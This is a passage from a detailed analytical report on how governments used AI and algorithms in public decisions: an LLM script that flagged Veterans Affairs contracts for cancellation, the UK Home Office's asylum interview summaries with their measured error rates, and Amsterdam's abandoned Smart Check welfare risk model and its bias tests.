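In a third of the cases it flagged, the model's stated reason was that employees could do the work. Contracts don't contain the facts needed to judge that. The department had a hiring freeze, and the administration was planning to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, said that judging what staff could take on requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available workforce. He added that contractors often do such work more cheaply, and that having staff do it could draw them away from patients. Lavingia agreed that some of the jobs were better left to contractors.

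The model also failed where the instructions were clear. Lavingia had told it never to mark 17 kinds of audit and inspection as munchable, including audits of medical billing. It marked many audit and compliance contracts anyway, calling them "soft services". In one answer it described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but still classed it as "an administrative support function". The contradictory instructions may have contributed, but a stronger model would probably have followed the explicit exceptions more often.

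The script therefore fell short in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Longer input would have supplied the missing pages, and a better model would have followed the list of exceptions more reliably. Even with both, the script would still have lacked data on how many biomedical technicians the department employed in Maryland and whether it was allowed to hire another. Jaquith's description of AI as "absolutely the wrong tool for this" was fair for a 2025 script that read six pages, but the general claim has weakened now that models can read whole contracts and look up values in a database. Coglianese's objection still holds wherever nobody gives the model the staffing facts.

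### Corrections in one direction

Lavingia revised his instructions as he went, and one part of the final version is headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors". In its three entries, numbered 2 to 4, he told the model to cancel work on the lifecycle management of drugs, backup administrative roles, and extensions of renovation contracts not directly tied to patient care. All three corrected the model for flagging too few contracts.

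Lavingia thought the list dated from a session in which someone at DOGE had complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". He guessed that he had disagreed with the first entry and dropped it.

Developers normally improve a classifier by collecting both the items it wrongly flagged and the items it missed. If they collect only the contracts it missed, each revision makes it flag more, and nobody learns how many of the flagged contracts the department needs. Somebody evidently thought the model needed the long list of protected audits, so the list may have come from contracts it had wrongly flagged. But Lavingia did not label the list as a correction, and the script kept flagging audits.

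No published account describes a test of the script against the judgment of people who knew the contracts. Officials could easily have picked 200 contracts at random and asked the staff who managed them to mark which ones the department could do without. Lavingia could then have compared their answers with the model's in an afternoon. Because the script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, even a modest share of wrong answers threatened hundreds of hospital services.

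### Why the model was old

Lavingia said he used an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it. He was also short of time. A presidential order issued in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, so the deadline was the end of March at the latest. He started on 17 March, finished the first version of the script on his second day using AI to help write the code, and spent the rest of the week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

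He told ProPublica that reviewing 90,000 contracts by hand in that time was impossible, and for a handful of DOGE staff it was. But if an experienced employee needed half an hour per contract, reviewing the 76,000 contracts the department counted would have taken 38,000 hours, or a month's work for about 240 of its nearly half a million employees. Although this would have been a heavy burden on its contracting offices, they could have used public databases to rank the contracts by value, started with the largest, and left those worth US$35,000 until later.

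Even without a deadline, Lavingia could not simply have switched to the best model on the market. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an assessor examines a cloud service's security against a common standard, and agencies can then rely on that assessment instead of repeating it. Each agency must still authorise the service for its own systems, sometimes only for certain kinds of data, and it needs a contract to pay for it. Many agencies also keep a list of the tools their staff may use.

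Each of these steps applies to a particular product at a particular time. Suppose an agency buys access to a model in the spring, and the supplier releases a much better one in the autumn. The agency may have to find out whether its contract and security assessment cover the new model, and who can add it to the list. Until it has done so, staff use the spring model even for new tasks because it is the one available, without anyone having decided that it is right for them.

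The approvals exist for good reasons, since contracts contain suppliers' prices and some concern individual patients. The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) released a letter in which two of its members listed, among the contracts the department had ended, one to convert a van for a particular veteran. They also asked the inspector general what DOGE had done to protect personal information. An old model inside the department's approved service was quite possibly safer for the data than a new one outside it. But a security approval shows that a service keeps documents safe and does not measure its accuracy. Testing whether a system works falls under separate federal rules for high-impact AI.

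Agencies also find it hard to judge what they are buying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that officials had difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals and understanding the costs of AI. The agencies it spoke to did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases. Their use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

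In testimony to a congressional subcommittee about the use of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO reported that the department had not yet carried out 26 recommendations on managing information technology, or another to update its inventory of AI systems. Without an up-to-date inventory, an agency will struggle to notice which of its models are outdated.

### What the department's staff reviewed

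Lavingia said he knew others would vet his list, and that the department terminated no contract "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." On this account, the script did risk selection by choosing contracts for officials to examine. It also had an advantage over the Dutch model because it gave a written reason for each answer. An official who saw "not found" in every field beside the ceiling-lift contract had a good chance of spotting the problem.

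The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, gave a similar account. He called the examination of contracts a "commonsense precedent" and said that decisions came from "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the employees responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials. The department would not cancel contracts for services to veterans, or for work it could not do itself, unless it had a contingency plan. Secretary Doug Collins and his officials said repeatedly that the cancellations would not harm veterans.

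The best evidence about these reviews concerns a round of cuts in February 2025, before Lavingia arrived. On 21 February, according to Bureaucracy Times, officials received 1,049 contract actions (the individual orders and agreements that make up contracts) and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from senior officials and report back. That is about 95 an hour, shared among several offices. Some offices did not finish, and the head of one said that DOGE representatives and the department's senior advisers ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

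The department had a sensible questionnaire, but staff had no time to use it properly. Its questions covered whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required specialised skills that the department could not hire, or was merely for administrative support.

Some employees had to defend a contract in a single sentence of no more than 255 characters, according to an internal email that ProPublica obtained. Even a contract manager who knew exactly what a service did could pass on only about 40 words, so the senior officials deciding whether to keep the contract received far less text than the model later did.

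Human review worked better when people with authority took part. At the end of February Collins announced nearly US$2 billion in cancellations, covering about 875 contracts. According to Fahrenthold and colleagues, Steven Lieberman, the department's acting head of health, emailed senior officials within two hours to identify more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. By the next morning the department had halted all the terminations in progress. After a further week of review, officials removed about 300 contracts from the list, according to Military Times (2025).

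Those officials had the standing and the information to object, and they got a week. But Lieberman acted only after the secretary had announced the cuts, and in many cases DOGE and the department's leaders had already overruled the staff who objected first.

### What the department cancelled

Lavingia's script cannot have chosen the 585 contracts in the department's "nearly 600" cancellations, although several accounts link the two. The Department of Veterans Affairs announced the cancellations in early March in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), after a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. Lavingia wrote the script about two weeks later.

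The numbers in circulation count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 875 | Contracts the department planned to cancel in late February 2025, before the script |
| 585 | Contracts whose cancellation it announced in early March, also before the script |
| Over 2,000 | Contracts the script marked as munchable, as counted by ProPublica |
| Over 4,000 | Possible new cuts that Lavingia identified, as reported by Fahrenthold and colleagues |
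| At least two dozen | Contracts on the script's list that ProPublica found cancelled by June 2025 |
| 435 | Contract actions that the inspector general found the department had terminated |

The two dozen canceled contracts included maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, blood sample analysis by Columbia University for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. The script had flagged these contracts, but that does not prove it caused their cancellation. DOGE could, for example, have already targeted them in February.

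Lavingia doubts that his list had much effect. He told Fahrenthold and colleagues that DOGE had lost its credibility at the department by the time he arrived, and that nobody seemed to listen when he proposed more than 4,000 cuts. He has an obvious interest in playing down his part, but other evidence supports him. The reporters found that after February the department's leaders treated DOGE's targets more as options than as orders, and that from March they revived at least 35 contracts they had cancelled.

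The inspector general's figures also suggest that the script had limited influence. In September 2026 the office reported on 2,210 contract actions. The department had ended 435 of them "for convenience", the legal term for ending a contract because it suits the government and not because the supplier is at fault. It had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them for convenience, according to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. Even if all 435 had been on the script's list, which the dates make very unlikely, they would be about a fifth of the contracts it flagged. The count leaves out contracts that the department reduced in scope or allowed to expire, so the script may have influenced some decisions that the count misses.

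The 435 terminated contracts were worth about US$1.1 billion. The department had first reported US$120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Most of the entries on a list it sent to Congress in July 2025 were not cancellations. About 1,300 were supply orders and other agreements that had ended in the normal way, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official told the inspector general that DOGE wanted credit for any contract that ended.

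The inspector general made no recommendations and found that contracting officers had generally followed federal purchasing rules when they ended contracts. Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reported the same mix of hurried reviews and compliant terminations. The purchasing rules mostly govern how an agency ends a contract and settles with the supplier, so an official can follow them and still end a service that a hospital needs.

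In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, wrote to the inspector general that the committee's minority staff had examined more than 650 contract terminations in federal databases. A majority of the contracts appeared to be for services directly to veterans or for critical operations. These included more than 150 connected with the quality of care and preparation for hospital accreditation, and four for cancer and tumour registries. The staff classified the contracts by what the suppliers did, so the findings show what was at risk but not whether any patient went without care. Department officials maintained that the terminations had done no damage.

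The senators also asked the inspector general to find out which contracts identified by Lavingia the department had ended, and whether the use of AI had broken any rule. Blumenthal had already blamed the script at a public forum he led earlier that month. He said DOGE had used AI to "identify keywords" and then cut wholesale, according to Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025). The script instead asked a model to judge the text, which is more flexible and harder to predict than a keyword search.

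Benjamin Ambrose, a witness at the forum, said DOGE had cancelled a contract he had worked on to help modernise the department's electronic health records. Representative Mark Takano suspected that the algorithm had mistaken the contract for a duplicate. That is possible, but Lavingia had told the model to spare health record systems that directly supported patient care, so a person may just as well have made the decision. Ambrose's team had fixed faults between computer systems that stopped veterans from getting benefits, and he said nobody at the department was left to do that work.

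Randy Reese of Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, said he was satisfied with how well the department had avoided damaging changes, and did not mind if DOGE believed it had cut more than it had. That was a reasonable view, but the false entries made it much harder for anyone else to find out what had been cut. The department explained in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that an earlier list fell short of 585 because winding down a contract can take months.

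The department declined to say whether it would keep using the script. By July 2025 it said it had identified 31,000 contracts that it could end or reduce, but it gave no list. In a March 2025 email to DOGE, a senior official also proposed using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims, of which the department receives more than two million a year. A pilot was deciding 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, compared with an average of 130 days for all claims, and the official wanted to raise that share to 30% and then higher. Faster decisions would help many veterans, but a disability decision settles what the department owes someone, and the medical evidence for it can be on any page of the file.

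## Asylum interview summaries in Britain: a measured shortfall before wider use

Since April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims in Britain have been able to use a language model to summarise claimants' interviews. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested the tool in 2024 and found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing. It published that figure a year before the rollout, in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Australia's Department of Human Services also measured its errors before Robodebt began, but kept the result to itself.

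The department tested two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about a claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's own country reports. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the department to suspend both tools.

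The summary tool loses facts because a short summary has to leave out most of what the claimant said. It does not need to cut off transcripts at a fixed length, the way the Veterans Affairs script cut off contracts, because a 50-page transcript fits within GPT-4o's context window.

### Why small details matter in an asylum claim

To qualify as a refugee, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. Few people who have fled can prove what happened to them with documents, so officials often have to judge whether their account is believable. They compare what the claimant said on different occasions and check it against reports about the country. The facts they need can therefore be small, such as a date, the order of two events, or whether the claimant saw something or only heard about it.

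Two refusals from before the trials show how much can depend on such details. The Independent reported that in 2023 the Home Office rejected the claims of two sisters who said a gang had threatened them, because their accounts were "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence". In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-000848*, an Iranian man's appeal, the department relied on the timing of his attendance at demonstrations, arguing that he had suddenly begun going to more of them after losing an earlier appeal and was trying to strengthen his claim.

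Suppose a man tells his interviewer that the police came to his house twice. He was at home the first time, and his mother told him about the second. The summary records only that police visited his home twice and that he fears arrest. At an earlier interview, he said he had met the police once. An official who compares that earlier record with the summary may see a contradiction, although the transcript explains it. Every statement in the summary is true, so someone checking it sentence by sentence would find no error.

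The loss can also favour the claimant. If the man had given two different dates for the first visit, a summary that mentioned only one would hide an inconsistency the official ought to ask about.

Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that officials generally had two hours for an interview, and that some had asked applicants to limit their answers. Facts that applicants were not allowed to give in the interview never reach the transcript, so a better summary cannot recover them.

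### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office compared officials who had each tool with others who worked without it. They logged their own times.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
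| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26 of 60 in the first phase | 39 of 50 |
| Would continue to use it | 65% | 54% |

The 23-minute saving was a 32% cut, which implies that officials spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the summary tool and about 49 with it. In the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% (11 of 26 respondents) thought it gave the right amount of information. The second survey drew only six replies, and the department left them out of its analysis.

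Technical specialists checked every summary before any decision maker could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. None of the summaries showed where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result. Among users of the summaries that passed, 23% were not fully confident in the information.

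The results on time, confidence and decisions therefore reflect the tool's output after a specialist had removed the worst of it. The 23 minutes also covers only the decision makers' time, not the time specialists spent checking.

### Whether decisions got better or worse

Home Office reviewers scored a sample of decisions on Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Similar shares of decisions passed with and without each tool, and the reviewers did not attribute any failure to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality", but the pilot could not establish that.

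It did not publish the sample size. Even if the reviewers had scored every case, the groups would have been small. Tuckett calculated that 51% of decisions across the main asylum units were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. At that rate, with 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the shares of satisfactory decisions could easily differ by 11 percentage points through chance alone, so the tool could have spoiled one decision in 20 without anyone being able to tell.

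A passing score also doesn't mean that the official used the right facts, because a reviewer can spot an omission only by going back to the transcript. The department could have tested this more directly by giving the same transcripts to two groups of officials, one with summaries and one without, and comparing their decisions and the facts they relied on. It could also have followed the cases through their appeals, but the inspector found that since a change of computer system the department had been unable to tell its decision units how appeals against their decisions had ended.

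The evaluation did acknowledge some of these limits. The pilots were too small to test whether outcomes changed for particular groups of claimants, and the participating units were not representative. The department recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely at first, and fully evaluating them afterwards.

### An official with the transcript and little time

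Unlike MiDAS, which could find someone guilty of fraud without an official opening the file, the British tools leave the decision to a person who has the whole transcript. A minister said in an April 2026 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. If they do, a bad summary wastes a few minutes and does little other harm.

It is hard to tell from the time saving whether officials still read the transcripts. One official might read the transcript carefully, use the summary as a reminder when writing the decision, and lose nothing. Another might read the summary and skim the transcript. Both would record a shorter review, so the pilot's time logs could not distinguish them. Officials told the department's researchers that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often misjudge what has influenced them.

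Officials have strong reasons to skim. In the inspector's 2025 survey, 84% of decision makers said that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality, and the department raised its productivity targets that July. Staff typically left the job after about 11 months. Over 800 people joined in 2023 through recruitment campaigns that did not test for the skills the job needs, such as analysing evidence. New staff benefit most from a summary but are also the least likely to notice what it has left out.

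The "interview-decide" model, in which the official who conducts the interview also decides the claim, offers some protection because that official heard the account in person and may remember that it was the mother who saw the second police visit. In the same survey, 73% of decision makers said their unit always or often used this model. The protection is lost when the interviewer leaves and a colleague takes over the file.

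### The rollout and the 203 summaries

The Home Office had good reasons to want faster decisions. At the end of 2023, 97,787 cases were waiting for a first decision, and long waits are hard on claimants and expensive for the government. The number had fallen to about 58,500 by October 2025, before the summary tool was in general use. The Electronic Immigration Network, a British immigration law information service, reported in 2025 that the department expected the two tools together to save up to an hour per case. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, said the technology "does not make decisions on Asylum applications" and only helped officials analyse information, according to Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month*.

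All decision makers had the policy search tool by July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Between April and July 2026, the department's experts checked 203 live summaries. Of these, 22% failed the first check, and 30 of the 56 that reached a second stage failed there, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

It is unclear how the two stages fit together. If the second was a closer look at doubtful cases, the better estimate is 30 out of 203, or 15%. With a sample of that size, the true rate would be between about 10% and 20%. In that case, the live tool probably did somewhat worse than the pilot's 9%, although the experts may simply have been stricter.

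The marking rules make a direct comparison harder. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, based on the department's replies to freedom of information requests, that a summary could not fail solely for leaving out important facts. In the pilot, by contrast, specialists had removed summaries for missing information. If this is right, the later check was weakest on the kind of error that summarising is most likely to cause, and the 15% and 22% figures understate the problem.

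Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 summaries were about 0.3% of those produced in those months, based on some 70,000 cases. Even if there were half as many cases, the share would be under 1%. A random sample of 203 is enough for a usable estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't protect the other claimants. In the pilot, a specialist stopped each bad summary before it reached an official. Without that check, at a 15% failure rate, about 10,000 unfit summaries out of 70,000 would have reached officials.

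Officials reported seven errors in those four months, according to Illingworth. They may have found many more and relied on the transcript without filing a report, so the department cannot count on users to tell it how often the tool fails.

There is also little sign yet of faster decisions overall. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so the tools may not have slowed anyone down, but the figures do show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript is a small part of what determines how long a claim takes.

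Checks on the policy search tool have stopped. Ministers said in April 2026 that expert testing was continuing, but in August the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that it had ended. By then, the chief inspector had described the tool's effectiveness and reliability as varied.

### A country report that nobody could find

In July 2026 a judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the lower immigration tribunal, considered the case of a Moroccan woman who said she had been forced into marriage as a child. The Home Office had refused her claim, citing a country policy and information note (CPIN) from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco was safe for women in her position. The first judge accepted the reference. The Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note, and neither could the department's country policy team. He concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed",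 according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*.

He thought the refusal letter looked like AI-generated text, but said this was unproven. The department later produced a different internal note, which did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) on the news site Bladi.net. The judge found a procedural irregularity, and her claim continues.

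Nobody has linked the letter to either official tool, and if AI was involved, another program is at least as likely to have been the source. The inspector found that officials had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Whatever the source, an official signed the letter and a judge relied on it, and neither discovered that the note was missing. Finding what a summary has left out takes longer than the few minutes needed to check a reference to a public document, because the checker has to read the whole transcript.

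### Legal objections and a possible inspection

In March 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published legal advice it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argued that officials have a duty to consider all relevant evidence, and that using a summary risks overlooking some of it or getting facts wrong. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, they also thought the department was probably breaking the law by not telling claimants that it used the tools.

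Data protection law is also a difficulty. A claimant can correct the interview record but does not see the summary, so nobody who knows the facts can point out that the mother saw the second police visit. The department can answer that the summary is not evidence and that the official must go back to the transcript. That is a good answer if officials do go back, but the department has not shown that they do.

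Critics have asked for the tools' equality assessments since 2025, when the department refused to release one to Foxglove, which campaigns on technology in public services, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had completed the assessments before the pilots and intended to publish an updated version after the rollout, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

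In October 2026 the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while choosing topics for the next year's inspections. The inspectorate declined to confirm whether it would investigate. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it was "already committed to publishing updated evaluations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

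## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model stopped after its pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam began working on Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model that chose welfare applications for investigation. The city measured the model's failings and abandoned it in November 2023, whereas the Home Office measured how often its interview summaries were wrong and then gave the tool to every asylum decision maker.

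Outsiders know much about the project because the city was unusually open. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked for documents, code and data, and the city complied at once. In other investigations, its reporters had fought for more than a year to get such material. They spent eight months testing the model and published the results in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and a Dutch newspaper. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main article.

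### Choosing whom to investigate

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can refer them to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and the first payment may be delayed. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

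Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first selection of cases to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of those investigations. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. An internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

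Smart Check used risk scores to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

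### Fifteen facts and 3,400 old investigations

Smart Check was an AI model trained on past cases. It was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions up. Staff could therefore see what had raised a score, which nobody could do with the national benefits model. Smart Check scored applications from 0 to 1 and flagged those above 0.56.

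Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can serve as a proxy for ethnic origin.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which characteristics were associated with applications labeled "worth investigating". That label was a proxy for whether an application was correct, which was what the decision required, and the city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. Staff had also chosen these cases because something looked wrong, so the model learned little about ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

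This difference greatly affects what the cut-off means. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, including 56% of those scoring 0.56. If only 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation, but they otherwise resemble the training cases, an applicant with the same score has about a 9% chance of deserving it. An applicant would need a score of about 0.94 to have a 56% chance.

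### The welfare recipients' objection

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. The city's figures are roughly consistent with this: caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications, and more than half of investigations found nothing.

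The council changed the model but did not stop it. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, developers removed potentially discriminatory variables after the council objected to year of birth. The elected city councillors had less influence because the city told them about the project only in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

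The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model had treated people fairly depended on how one counted its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
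| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch, which explains both results. When groups differ in this way, no model that makes mistakes can equalise all four measures. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, because they made up a smaller part of their group.

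Amsterdam chose to aim for the same share of wrongly flagged applicants in every group, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each. The first version of the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

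The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

### Correcting the training data

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data include 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50 cases with that label. The developers do the reverse with the remaining cases. After reweighting, the model is less likely to treat features common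 among non-Western applicants as signs of a mistake.

In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Before reweighting, the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city said it had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

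Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of something similar. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly overall may still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that those errors are hard to detect.

### The model in live use

The city announced in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it selected applications better than staff did. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The city says the pilot lasted from April to August 2023, while the journalists say it lasted from June to August.

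The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and those it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation. The bias also changed direction:

| Who selected the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
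| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports thought the model flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low, as one would expect when half the cases in the training data deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but it would then have missed more incorrect applications. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting corrects for the pattern in one set of past cases, and it may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023.

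Chance may also have contributed to the gap between women and men. If equal numbers of each applied and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the model had wrongly flagged around 400 people, a quarter of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports described the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial.

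The city gives a more favorable account of the pilot on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they worked from counts of right and wrong flags for each group. The city supplied these counts too, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the counts.

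The disagreement is hard to settle because the pilot lacked a proper comparison group. The main article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. Both may be right. Under the procedure in the register, staff looked at every application, but only after the model had labelled it, so nobody made an independent choice. The city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier selections, made when different people were applying. It would have learned more if caseworkers had kept choosing which applications to investigate while the model scored the same applications without showing them the results. The city could then have investigated both selections, along with a random sample of applications.

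### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. The council backed the alderman on 17 April 2024.

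Certainty is a strict standard that the caseworkers would also have failed. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", which went further than the city's own finding. The model's poor selection was a stronger reason to stop, because it led to more investigations without better choosing whom to investigate, and so offered no benefit to justify the risk.

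Several things made the decision easier than in Australia, where officials did not act on a pilot's bad results. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers first, so it could compare the model with them. It had also stated publicly what the model was supposed to improve and promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, though the register entry gave no numerical threshold for failure.

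The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is less than three months of the savings it had projected. In Australia, Cabinet had approved a plan worth far more before the pilot there began. Amsterdam could go back to its old method at once because the caseworkers were still there.

Politics also mattered. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the national government less than three years earlier, and Groot Wassink expected other parties to hold him to account. But the scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because the national benefits agency at its centre still uses an algorithm that its auditor criticised in 2025, as Dagblad010 reported.

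Elsewhere, courts had to intervene, as with two of the cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems. One court halted SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud system, for violating the European Convention on Human Rights, and another ruled that an Idaho tool for setting disability care budgets was unconstitutional. Amsterdam's openness is also rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found limited evidence of how public-sector AI behaves once it is in use.

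### Back to the caseworkers

When the city ended the pilot, the choice went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had just documented. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always said so.

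Evidence from beyond Amsterdam supports Chen and Berkers' point. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The board had known of the analysis since December, but the minister called for an inquiry only after journalists reported it in October 2026.

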